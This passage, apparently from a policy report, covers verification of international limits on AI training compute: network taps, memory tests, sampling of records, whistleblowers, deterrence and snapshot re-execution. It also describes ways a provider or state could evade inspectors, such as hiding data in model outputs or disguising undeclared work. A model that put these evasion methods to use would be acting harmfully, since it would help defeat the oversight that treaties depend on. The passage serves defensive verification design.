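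The cross-checks depend on the hash having one correct value that either side can calculate. They would not work for a power meter, because the provider can't recalculate a reading.

### Storage, cost and what exists so far

The provider must keep everything it might later have to produce. To estimate how much that is, Cankaya and colleagues assumed a site with 100,000 accelerators, each generating 2,000 tokens a second all year. They also assumed that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting, and that the device hashes each packet separately. The last column scales their figures to the example site.

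| One year of traffic | 100,000 accelerators | 20,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated each second | 200 million | 40 million |
| Plaintext the provider keeps | 1,260 petabytes | 252 petabytes |
| Hashes the inspectors keep | 200 petabytes | 40 petabytes |
| Disk drives for the plaintext | €22.5 million | €4.5 million |
| Disk drives for the hashes, at the same price | €3.6 million | €0.7 million |

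The example site would store about 21 petabytes (21 million gigabytes) a month, roughly seven million times as much as its log of usage records. Cankaya and colleagues still put the cost of the drives for the plaintext below 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Their estimate covers bare drives for a single copy, without the servers and electricity to run them, but they also chose extremely wasteful assumptions. Packing several tokens into a packet and hashing packets in groups could cut the totals by orders of magnitude.

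Hashing packets in groups also protects customers. A one-token packet, like a short usage record, is easy to guess from its hash, because a language model typically picks each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could, in a month, recover stretches of ordinary text up to about seven tokens long. Guessing is infeasible when each hash covers 100 packets.

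Nobody had built the device when the paper appeared. The team had run a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while the 100,000-accelerator site would send out about 320 gigabits a second, some 8,000 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because other researchers have already cleaned packet headers at 100 gigabits a second with a reprogrammed network switch. The team estimates that 13% of the capacity of a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months, and the parts to cost less than the engineers' time.

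A demonstration would show whether the parts work together. It is harder to establish whether they can withstand a state that wants to break them, and Cankaya and colleagues call for specialists in digital and physical security to attack the design. Cankaya's wider system is at an even earlier stage. He presents it as a working draft, says its account of likely attacks is under-developed, and asks readers to point out errors.

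### A shared data centre for the tests

A year earlier, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a similar division between collecting evidence and examining it. In one of its two schemes, networking equipment commits to all the traffic of a group of machines, and an enclosure around the machines ensures they have no other connection. Cankaya and colleagues build on this idea and call the enclosed areas "digital perimeters".

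The main difference is where the examination happens. Harack and colleagues propose sending the provider's encrypted data to a neutral data centre that the parties jointly build, maintain and guard. Computers there would check the data against the earlier commitments and run the inspectors' tests, and neither side could read the other's secrets.

One shared building is easier to guard than an audit room at every site, and each extra room is another place where secrets could leak. But a shared building requires the provider to send its most valuable data off site and the parties to agree on a location. Cankaya prefers on-site rooms because no copy of the data, even encrypted, then leaves the facility. He accepts that fewer, shared rooms are possible if someone designs a secure way to transfer the data.

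Harack and colleagues also describe a way to make a provider take the tests seriously. Hardware at the site would encrypt a finished model with two keys, one held by the provider and one by the inspectors. The provider could not use the model until the neutral data centre had tested it and the inspectors had released their key. A provider that had spent months of computing on a model would want to clear up any discrepancy quickly.

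They think separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, but acknowledge many unanswered questions about the difficulty, cost and time of using them at scale. They judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

The other scheme relies on the confidential computing features of existing chips. A treaty could use both schemes at once, so that the taps would still work if the chips had a flaw.

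### Taps closer to the chips

Baker and colleagues would place some taps deeper inside the data centre, between racks, servers or even individual accelerators. These taps would log a random sample of the data that the machines exchange, and inspectors would compare it with what the declared job should produce. This would give them a much better view of the work. But the fastest links between accelerators use proprietary equipment, some of it in the same package as the chip. Tapping all of them would mean redesigning that equipment, which would lose much of the advantage of using installed hardware.

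Giving every data-centre accelerator its own tap or sensor would also require manufacturers to produce millions of devices. One per server rack would be far cheaper, but the inspectors' estimates would be less precise. Baker and colleagues think off-chip methods fit best where it doesn't matter much if a small fraction of computing goes undeclared. A small fraction could matter a great deal at the example site, where a provider could, given enough time, reach the treaty's limit with 1.6% of the accelerators.

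The two proposals also differ on how a provider could accept foreign devices next to its machines. Baker and colleagues would have both sides vet a simple, open design, oversee its manufacture, scan the finished devices and take some of them apart. Cankaya doesn't think inspection can establish that a device is trustworthy. He treats every digital chip as untrusted unless the side relying on it made it, and checks its output instead. His approach seems safer for a tap that hashes all the data, because the other side can recalculate the output. Vetting may be the only choice for sensors and for taps that record samples of the data.

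### Work whose results stay inside

The Secure Gateway Device can reveal what leaves a site, but an accelerator can run for months without sending anything out. Cankaya and colleagues say that a tap at the boundary does not directly prevent covert work, though it makes the results hard to remove from the site.

Monitoring traffic at the site's boundary protects against some violations better than others. In the hidden training run, 2,000 accelerators exchange data with one another for 90 days, and none of that traffic needs to cross the boundary. To use the finished model elsewhere, the provider has to export it through a tap. But if the provider uses the model on site, perhaps to design better software, it might need to export only a few pages of text.

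Smaller perimeters would help, and for machines that only run finished models, Cankaya suggests drawing them around pods of a few hundred accelerators. With 250 accelerators to a pod, the hidden run would need eight pods, and the heavy traffic between them would pass through taps where the inspectors expect mostly questions, answers and files. But the slower version of the run, on about 320 accelerators, could fit inside a single, somewhat larger pod.

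Small pods also don't suit legitimate training jobs that use thousands of accelerators. Inspectors would have to either put one large perimeter around all the accelerators, which would hide everything inside it from the boundary taps, or tap the fast internal links. Those links carry so much data that inspectors would probably have to sample it. Engineers are still studying whether passive splitters work reliably at such speeds.

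Cankaya's optional remedy is to test the machines' memory. If the provider says a pod is idle, the inspectors fill all its memory and disks with random data, then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments and time the replies. A pod full of random data has almost no room for a model. To resume a training run after the test, the provider would first have to move it out of the pod through a tap.

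Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. The test fails if the pod can quickly fetch the requested data from another machine, so inspectors have to disconnect the pod or measure very small delays in its responses. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. Disks may also have spare capacity that the test doesn't reach. The engineering company Amodo Design has reported first experiments.

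### Guards and hidden channels

A tap is useless if the servers have another connection to the outside. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous surveillance of the data centre's outer perimeter, the cables to the taps, everyone who enters and every device they touch. Inspectors would also install sensors for suspicious radio or sound signals and examine random samples of the equipment. He does not rely on seals or tamper-resistant cases alone to stop a capable state.

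The design relies heavily on these guards, but Cankaya and colleagues don't cover physical monitoring in their paper. Cankaya hasn't settled how to install the taps securely or how to power them. Both are practical problems at a site whose owner controls the building and the electricity.

Even a well-guarded site would leak some data, because electronic equipment gives off radio waves and affects its power supply. Cankaya thinks inspectors could realistically hold these leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not stop them. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a short answer or a design idea would take seconds or minutes. The audit room needs stricter protection, because the inspectors' computers handle the provider's secrets there, and even a few leaked bits could matter.

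The larger risk is in the permitted traffic. Language models can give slightly different answers to the same question, and a provider could use that variation to hide information in ordinary replies. Suppose a site with 200,000 accelerators runs at full capacity and the provider controls every answer. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 40 megabits a second could escape even if inspectors re-ran the jobs, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. A site a tenth of the size would need a little over three weeks. They favour making models' outputs exactly repeatable, so that the provider has no variation to use. Until that works, they consider this leak by far the biggest gap in the device. The device also does nothing to limit hidden messages coming into the site.

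### Traffic that is hard to explain

Random checks work best if the provider can account for everything on the cable, but much of the traffic has nothing to do with questions and answers. Administrators log in to fix machines, programs move jobs between servers, and other customers upload files. Cankaya asks how feasible it would be to require that incoming traffic account for all outgoing traffic. He doesn't claim to know what an AI data centre's traffic consists of, but his cost estimate for the taps assumes that the total is no more than 100 times the expected traffic of questions and answers.

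Unexplained traffic can hide cheating. It can also cause false alarms, because an honest provider may be unable to reproduce a past log-in session. Some data, such as temperature readings, cannot be recalculated at all. Cankaya and colleagues would have the device hash these data and the treaty limit how much of them may leave the site.

Encryption is a bigger problem for cloud providers than for the AI companies these designs are mainly meant for. A company that serves its own language model can read the questions and answers, but a provider that rents machines to account 4471 may carry only encrypted data. The device can still hash that data, but someone has to supply the keys later, and Baker and colleagues warn that taps are of no use without them. If only the drug company has the keys, the inspectors need its cooperation too. A treaty would have to require customers' contracts to include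 that duty, and specify what happens when a customer has gone bankrupt or lost its keys.

### From a lone provider to a hostile state

A provider acting alone gains little by editing its usage records, because the inspectors no longer rely on them. If it claims that 2,000 accelerators ran a weather model, it has to produce weather data and results that match the hashes. But it could run a small weather model on 50 accelerators and claim that the job took all 2,000. The hashes would match, so the inspectors would have to work out how much computing the job needed. The provider could also falsely report the accelerators as idle without being caught, unless the inspectors test the accelerators' memory or measure their power use.

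Colluding with a customer helps the provider less against the taps than it did against the auditors, because a false invoice can't change the taps' hashes, just as it couldn't change a chip's count. If the two companies withhold the keys, they fail the check. The customer could still help by collecting hidden messages, since it receives thousands of answers from the site every day.

Cankaya assumes that the provider is working with its government and every other company in the country. Disconnecting the taps would be as noticeable as stopping a log, so to cheat undetected, the government would have to make the inspectors' equipment produce false hashes that pass later checks. Cankaya counts on the risk of being caught to deter this. But the government could build a copy of the whole system and practise in secret until an attack worked reliably.

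A host government that wanted to cheat would probably do better to tamper with the building than with the inspectors' taps. It may have approved the plans, supplied the electricity and vetted the local staff years before any inspector arrived, and a single concealed cable would bypass every tap. Inspectors would have more reason to rely on the taps if they had watched the site being built. At an existing data centre, they would have to search the walls and floors first, then keep their own people there for as long as the host government let them stay.

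## The case that records cannot settle compliance between rival states

Whatever methods inspectors use, two governments must agree on what the evidence means, and sceptics doubt that rivals would. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as quoted in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

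Some common objections have little to do with usage records. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a US think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over its inputs, such as chips and energy. But inspectors can count chip-hours, which measure the use of one of those inputs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect an AI system's harmful outcomes in advance. That is a serious problem for a treaty on dangerous models, but less so for a limit on computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chips, unlike nuclear material, emit no radiation for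 border guards to detect. This makes secret sites harder to find, but the records of one known site could never reveal them anyway.

Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, supports limited monitoring but argues in *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. This argument does apply to usage records.

### Three inspections or seven

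In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, where they could also spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

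Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not results from seismology. Opponents of a ban could always find more reasons for doubt. For example, a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal, but how much this would help a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters emphasised how difficult the trick would be and what would happen to a state caught trying it.

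A similar dispute could arise over a treaty's computation limit, and the accuracy of the meters would not settle it. At the example site, even inspectors who can account for 95% of chip-hours might miss the slower run on 320 accelerators. An opponent of the treaty could cite that run as proof that nobody can verify compliance, while a supporter could reply that few governments would risk exposure for a model barely over the limit.

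### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Inspectors can easily monitor some weapons without learning much else. A missile silo, for example, is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter, by contrast, can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same machines may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

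Suppose the provider offers inspectors only a monthly total of chip-hours for the 20,000-accelerator site. The total reveals little sensitive information, but a two-week training run could easily go unnoticed in it. The inspectors ask for hourly entries for every accelerator, which show how often the machines fail, when a laboratory starts its experiments and how quickly the country could move chips to military work. The host government objects and removes the halls its armed forces use from the records. The inspectors then have less evidence about the halls they worry about most, so they ask for visits. This request makes the government more worried about spying.

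Daley describes this as a feedback loop, which AI accelerates. Better software could find a hidden run in incomplete data, but it could also extract more secrets from the data the provider shared. Because inspectors can keep the data, a cautious government has to consider what they might learn from it with the software available in ten years.

Daley's argument is qualitative, and he doesn't measure how strong the loop would be. The designs that keep readable data on site and send out only hashes are meant to give inspectors more assurance without exposing more secrets. Daley calls this property "filterability", meaning that the compliance result can be separated from everything else and the inspected side can check what the inspectors collected and kept. He considers it a conjecture that anyone could achieve this against a hostile state.

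### Millions of entries and a few thousand alarms

Inspectors can be left in doubt even with good instruments if they check enough records. Suppose they have a power sensor on each of the site's 20,000 accelerators and compare its reading with the usage record for every hour, making 14.4 million comparisons in a 30-day month. At an honest site, the readings follow a bell curve around the expected value, with a standard deviation of a few watts. An accelerator that is secretly working while recorded as idle draws, on average, four standard deviations more power than expected. The inspectors have to decide how large a gap should count as an alarm.

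| Gap that triggers an alarm | Alarms a month at an honest site | Share of false "idle" entries missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 typical errors | 328,000 | 2% |
| 3 typical errors | 19,400 | 16% |
| 4 typical errors | 456 | 50% |
| 5 typical errors | 4 | 84% |

With an alarm threshold of three typical errors, each entry has a 0.135% chance of raising a false alarm, so 14.4 million entries produce about 19,400 false alarms. If each takes an hour to investigate, one site needs about 120 full-time inspectors. Raising the threshold to five typical errors removes nearly all of this work, but most false entries then go undetected.

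However, random errors help a cheat less than the table suggests, because a training run needs so many false entries. The slower run on 320 accelerators produces 230,400 of them a month. Even at the highest threshold, about 36,600 would trigger alarms, compared with four alarms at an honest site. Inspectors looking for long runs could therefore set a high threshold and track the monthly number of alarms.

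An accidental fault that affects many machines at once is a harder problem. If a firmware update makes 400 idle accelerators draw as much extra power as those secretly in use, the site will produce 288,000 misleading readings in a month and about 45,700 alarms, more than the slower hidden run would cause.

### A fault, a software error or a lie

The inspectors could ask the provider to reverse the update and see whether the alarms stop. But a guilty provider could pause its training run at the same moment, or could have installed a faulty update on purpose as an excuse. Honest providers have some reason to expect such trouble, since most of the 23 certificate log failures that Ayer counted were mistakes.

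Ordinary variation in training speed can be as large as the violation. Baker and colleagues mention that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day. At the example site, that variation would equal the work of 200 to 400 accelerators, and the slower hidden run uses 320.

Compute accounting has a similar problem when inspectors infer hours from declared work. In one version that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors calculate

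chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation).

If inspectors assume that a good operator reaches 50% utilisation, an honest provider with 20,000 accelerators that manages only 40% can account for just 80% of its chip-hours, and the other 2.88 million a month look suspicious. If inspectors instead assume 40%, to be fair to such providers, one that secretly reaches 50% can finish its declared work on 16,000 accelerators and use the other 4,000 for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues would set the assumption at a level operators can reach in practice and give slower providers technical help to reach it. They acknowledge that this would mean sharing technology with a rival.

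### What insiders could reveal

Someone who took part in a deception could explain a mismatch that instruments can only detect. Baker and colleagues' six approaches to verification include whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, all of which they consider simpler to start than new hardware.

To hide a run at a known site, a provider probably needs AI researchers, managers of the computing cluster, people to defeat any monitoring equipment and officials to approve the plan. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. Anyone involved in hiding the run might tell inspectors that an operator had started a job outside the scheduler, or that an engineer had capped the entries in the usage records at 512 accelerators.

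A whistleblower programme would help such people come forward. The state could watch their homes and tamper with their phones, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the provider regularly send relevant staff to a building the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long conversation wouldn't give anyone away. Employees could privately read the parts of the provider's declarations that concern their own work. A technician who kept hall B running through March would recognise a false "idle" entry in the hall's records for that month without knowing anything about the training run. Rewards might encourage invented accusations, so the inspectors should pay only when they can confirm a report independently.

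*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites an American precedent in which three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. This led to a $415 million settlement in 2016 and $83 million in rewards. But the whistleblowers were reporting a company to their own government. An engineer who tells foreign inspectors about a state programme may be tried for treason, and an offer of asylum helps only if the engineer can leave. The host government could also limit the secret to a few people it has vetted and keeps under surveillance, and a few well-placed people may have been enough to carry out the fraud at Wirecard.

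Interviews can catch people who don't intend to reveal anything. Inspectors might separately ask three technicians which racks they repaired in March and compare the answers with the usage records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work on site, question employees and examine the equipment could make a secret training run extremely difficult. But a government could coach the staff, insist on having an official in the room or send impostors. Inspectors can test whether a supposed network engineer knows the job. Reliable lie detection doesn't exist, though, and Baker and colleagues advise against developing it because governments could abuse it.

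### Evidence that needs no invitation

National intelligence agencies don't need the host government's consent. An agency might steal the schedule that the operators really used or intercept an order to relabel jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely partly on the rivals to expose each other, since the United States has a strong incentive to reveal Chinese cheating, and vice versa.

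The host government would respond with counterintelligence, and it could dispute any evidence that emerged. If an agency produces a stolen schedule showing that hall B was in use, the provider can call it a forgery. The hashes would not help, because they match the false entries the provider committed to at the time. To convince other countries, the agency might have to reveal how it got the document, which could endanger its source.

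Satellites provide evidence that is easier to share. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial images can show details smaller than a metre, and that infrared images can reveal the heat of computing equipment. A provider that recorded a whole building as idle would struggle to explain an image showing it hot. Hiding 2,000 accelerators among 20,000 is much easier, because the site is already hot. Measurements of a site's total electricity use have the same weakness, and Wasil and colleagues think such coarse figures might reveal only large violations. A government could also hide the machines by putting them underground, pumping their heat into a lake or building the data centre inside a power plant. Baker and colleagues reply that unusual construction involves specialist contractors, who could become whistleblowers.

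Unlike most of the evidence discussed so far, evidence from insiders can become stronger when a provider colludes with its customer, because staff at both companies may then know about the deception. A provider acting without its government's involvement also risks an employee reporting it to the country's own authorities. If the host government is involved, that risk disappears and the government can obstruct interviews and whistleblowing, so inspectors would depend more on foreign intelligence and satellites.

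### Deterring a state that has to stay hidden

Supporters of verification reply that inspectors don't need certainty. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced the idea of a covert adversary, an opponent that is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. A state that signs a treaty and violates it in secret fits this description. If p is the chance of detection, C the cost of exposure and G the gain from cheating, the state is deterred when

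p × C > G.

If a secret training run is worth 10 units to a government and exposure would do it 50 units of harm, any chance of detection above 20% should deter the government. Several weak detection methods can together provide that chance, and the government has to allow for methods it doesn't know about.

False alarms weaken this deterrent. Cryptographic protocols can be designed so that an honest party is never accused, but an honest data centre can be. If an honest state faces a chance f of the same punishment, complying also has an expected cost, and the condition becomes

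(p − f) × C > G.

With a 30% chance of detection and no false accusations, cheating raises a state's expected punishment by 15, which is enough to deter it. If an honest state has a 15% chance of being punished by mistake, cheating raises the expected punishment by only 7.5, which is not enough. Inspectors therefore have to distinguish faults from lies to deter cheating, as well as to be fair.

The gain from cheating could also be too large for any plausible punishment to deter it. Daley concedes that a lead in AI might give one country a lasting, decisive advantage, in which case that country would have little reason to accept monitoring at all. Exposure also harms a cheat much less if it comes too late for the other side to respond.

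*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models that last problem. Two countries pause the development of advanced AI but keep installing chips, so either could advance faster if it secretly resumed. In the worked example, one country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.74 months. As the catch-up time shrinks, deterrence requires more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

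The dates depend on assumed values for national gains and monitoring costs, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan's monitoring cost includes resources but not the secrets a country reveals by being monitored. If governments also counted those secrets, as Daley expects them to, the agreement would fail sooner in the model.

### From a query to a pause

A treaty can prevent every mismatch from becoming an accusation by agreeing beforehand on what happens next. Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity. Applied to the alarms from hall B, they might work as follows:

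1. The inspectors ask for an explanation. A standing commission of experts from both sides examines the firmware update and any similar faults elsewhere.
2. If the explanation is unconvincing, the inspectors concentrate on hall B, with more sampled records, more interviews and a new count of the chips. The IAEA sometimes repeats a nuclear plant's inventory in this way. Because the process is slow and expensive, operators have a reason to keep good records.
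3. The automated tests release more detail than usual. If that fails too, more people may examine the declarations, and eventually the inspectors may read the provider's code.
4. In an extreme case, the inspectors demand that the provider switch off the suspect machines while the investigation continues.

Switching off the whole site would cost $960,000 a day at $2 a chip-hour, so the parties would need to decide who pays if the alarm was false. They would also need deadlines. If the alarm comes on the first day of the larger hidden run, the provider has three days to answer the query, and the closer investigation takes a week, a pause could begin on day 10, before the run passes the limit after about two weeks. A host government could use up the time by delaying visas or asking for clarification of the inspectors' questions.

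A patient cheat might also keep each incident too ambiguous to punish. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, so that repeated unexplained faults add up to a serious penalty. An unlucky honest provider would face them too. Daley gives closer inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access as examples of graduated consequences. He also cautions that inspections give no useful warning if they find a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

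### Answers limited to pass or fail

Tests could address the fear of spying by reporting only whether a site complies. According to Lawfare, existing cryptographic techniques let one party run an agreed program on its private data, show another party the result, and prove that it used the right program and data, without revealing anything else.

Inspectors could still learn a good deal from many small answers. If they may ask whether more than 10,000 accelerators were idle, then whether more than 5,000 were, and so on, each answer halves the range, so fifteen answers are enough to find the exact number among 20,000. The treaty would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors may ask them. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he doesn't think it shows that a whole inspection system could withstand a state.

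A bare "fail" also makes ambiguous findings harder to resolve, because it doesn't distinguish a faulty sensor from a hidden run. Baker and colleagues would let the tests release more information as suspicion grows, but warn that even a few kilobytes could contain a valuable algorithm. When the tests release more, the parties face Daley's problem again, though only for the small share of records under investigation.

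### What Chinese and foreign researchers could agree on

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese and foreign authors. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude that verification could widen the scope for cooperation on risks that cross borders. They draw on past cooperation to examine the possibilities and limits, and recommend turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. One such claim would be "The site used no more than this many chip-hours for training", rather than "The country develops AI responsibly".

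Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches, but they don't claim that these are ready. The mechanisms differ in maturity, and finding arrangements that Washington and Beijing would both accept requires more research, testing and talks with public authorities and companies. They give some support to each side of the argument, because they consider verification worth pursuing but leave open whether any particular arrangement would satisfy both governments.

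They also call for research and development that both countries can trust. There is a precedent in the nuclear talks, where an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later included in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its members showed that rivals can agree on what instruments detect before they agree on a treaty. Daley thinks AI is changing too quickly for such a timetable. He proposes short rounds of tests to measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how soon it gives a warning. These could begin as parallel national or unofficial exercises.

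## Can false or missing entries be found out?

Much of the disagreement about usage records depends on whether inspectors could detect false or missing entries. Inspectors can test an existing entry by repeating some of the work it describes. To find work that was never recorded, they have to start from the chips and determine what each one was doing.

### Picking records at random

Inspectors would wait until the provider has committed to its records, then pick a few at random to check, because repeating everything the example site computes would take a second site of the same size. As in Cankaya's audit room, the provider would supply the code, data and settings for each selected job, and a trusted machine would repeat part of the job.

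Suppose a fraction p of the records is false. A record drawn at random is then true with probability 1 − p. If the inspectors draw k records, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of drawing at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Cankaya and colleagues consider a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records. With 3,200 challenges, inspectors have a 96% chance of drawing a false one. If 10% of the records are false, as with the hidden run on 2,000 accelerators, 44 challenges give a 99% chance. Hiding the slower run on 320 accelerators requires falsifying only 1.6% of the records, so inspectors need 286 challenges for the same chance. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a site ten times the size with the same share of false records would need no more challenges.

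The formula assumes that every challenge to a false record exposes it. If a challenge exposes a false record only half the time, p/2 replaces p, and the number of challenges needed rises from 44 to 90. The formula also assumes that the provider can't predict which records the inspectors will choose. A provider that could predict this could keep those records accurate and falsify the rest.

### Why large jobs need more of the draws

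The calculation assumes that all records cover equal amounts of computing, which is true if each covers one accelerator for one hour. Many metering systems instead write one record per rental. Suppose the site has 5,000 rentals in 90 days, and one of them is the hidden run, disguised as a weather model, which accounts for a tenth of the chip-hours. Inspectors who draw 44 records at random have less than a 1% chance of picking it.

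The inspectors can fix this by drawing chip-hours at random. The site's 43.2 million chip-hours are numbered in log order, the inspectors pick a random number, and the provider has to justify the record that contains that chip-hour. Each draw now has a one-in-ten chance of landing on the hidden run, so 44 draws again give a 99% chance of hitting it at least once.

A provider might respond by understating the run's size. If it records 2,000 chip-hours instead of 4.32 million, the inspectors will almost certainly never draw that record. But the total of the site's records will then be 4.318 million chip-hours too low, as it would be if entries for that amount were missing.

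### Repeating a training run from its snapshots

Many proposals for testing AI developers this way build on a scheme by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model of the previous year. It works as follows:

1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a copy of whatever part of a model's weights is in the chip's memory, and logs a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
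3. Inspectors examine the logs of a random sample of chips. For every snapshot they find, the developer has to name the matching transcript.
4. The two sides securely check that retraining from the transcript would have produced that snapshot.

The same formula applies to the chips. If the hidden run left snapshots on 2,000 of the site's 20,000 accelerators, inspectors who examined 44 at random would have a 99% chance of picking at least one that held a snapshot. If the provider had described the run as a weather model, it would then have to explain why the chip had held a language model's weights.

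Inspectors need to know that the transcript leads to the snapshot and that no other valid transcript could have led there. Otherwise the provider could train a forbidden model and then invent a harmless history for it. Shavit adapted this check from earlier research on "proof of learning", in which a developer proves that it did the work of training a model. He presented the whole scheme as a high-level design that depends on several unsolved problems, and said its guarantees might have to be weakened if those problems couldn't be solved.

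Large jobs are slow to repeat. If a job ran on 2,000 accelerators that depended on each other's results, inspectors can't repeat one accelerator's work on its own. With 64 accelerators and enough memory, they would need about half an hour to repeat one minute of the run. They would therefore repeat only a short stretch, starting from one saved version of the model and comparing the result with the next.

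To check the recorded chip-hours too, the inspectors have to time their own run and scale it up, but a dishonest provider can add useless steps to make a small job look large. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution still needs research. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer could smuggle in extra computation through files it describes as training data. For example, a file listed as ordinary text might contain the results of a separate, undeclared job. The declared run would then repeat perfectly, but the recorded total would be too low because it left out the undeclared job.

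Such tricks are easier with the customer's help. A provider acting alone has to invent a working job, complete with data.

### When an honest repeat gives a different answer

A computer running the same model twice on the same question may not produce exactly the same numbers. Chips round each result to a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions matters. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. On an accelerator, the order can depend on how many customers' questions it is processing together. A tiny difference may then make a language model produce a different word, after which the two answers diverge.

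A cheating provider could run a faster version of the declared model, for example one that uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and blame the differences in the results on rounding. On NVIDIA's A100, the peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic is double that for 16-bit, so the provider could in principle free up as much as half the recorded hours for other work.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a statistical test for comparing a provider's tokens with recomputed ones. The inspectors recompute each token on a trusted machine, using the same starting value for the random choices, and give the provider's token a score. They then decide whether the scores fit ordinary rounding differences or a real departure, such as the wrong model, lower precision or different settings.

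Rare errors add up over many challenges, as they do with alarms from power sensors. Suppose one honest repeat in 1,000 fails by accident. Inspectors should then expect about three failures in 3,200 challenges at an honest site. At a site where 0.1% of the records are false, they should expect about three more, which would be hard to distinguish from bad luck. To find a fraction p of false records, inspectors need an accidental failure rate well below p. If 10% of the records were false, as with the larger hidden run, an error rate of one in 1,000 would hardly matter.

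The alternative is to remove the variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that most causes of variation, including the hardware, software versions and division of the model among chips, stay fixed while a model serves customers. The main exception is the batch size, the number of requests processed together. If the provider records the batch size and the fixed settings with each output, the inspectors can reproduce the output exactly. The researchers predicted exact outputs on NVIDIA's L40, L40S, A100 and H100 accelerators. With this method, any difference between the recorded and reproduced outputs is a failure, and the provider can no longer blame rounding, though it might still blame a faulty chip.

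These methods apply to inference, the running of a finished model. Training is harder to repeat exactly because thousands of accelerators combine their results at every step, and small differences can grow as the run continues. This is another reason to repeat short stretches between saved versions of the model instead of the whole run.

### Counting what is left over

Random challenges can only test records that exist. For missing ones, inspectors need compute accounting. If the site has N accelerators, the period lasts T hours, and V is the number of chip-hours the inspectors have verified, then the unexplained remainder is

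R = N × T − V.

The inspectors then check whether R is large enough for a violation. At the example site, N × T is 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days, and a run that just reaches the treaty's limit takes about 694,000. If the inspectors have verified 95% of the total, R is 2.16 million, enough for three such runs. They have to verify about 98.4% to rule out even one such run.

That percentage depends on the assumed speed of the hidden job and the assumed length of the period. The figure of 694,000 chip-hours is for a job that runs at 40% of the chips' peak speed. At 60%, the job would need only 463,000, and the inspectors would have to verify 98.9%. A provider that spread the job over a year could reach the limit with about 80 accelerators, or 0.4% of the site. A treaty might therefore need to set a maximum period over which inspectors add up unexplained hours, based on how long a training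 run can last before newer models make it pointless.

A hidden run could also be split across sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that advances in distributed training could let several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out one large run. Inspectors would then have to add up the unexplained chip-hours from all the sites. Ten sites the size of the example, each with 1% of its chip-hours unexplained, would together have 4.32 million unexplained chip-hours, as many as the larger hidden run uses.

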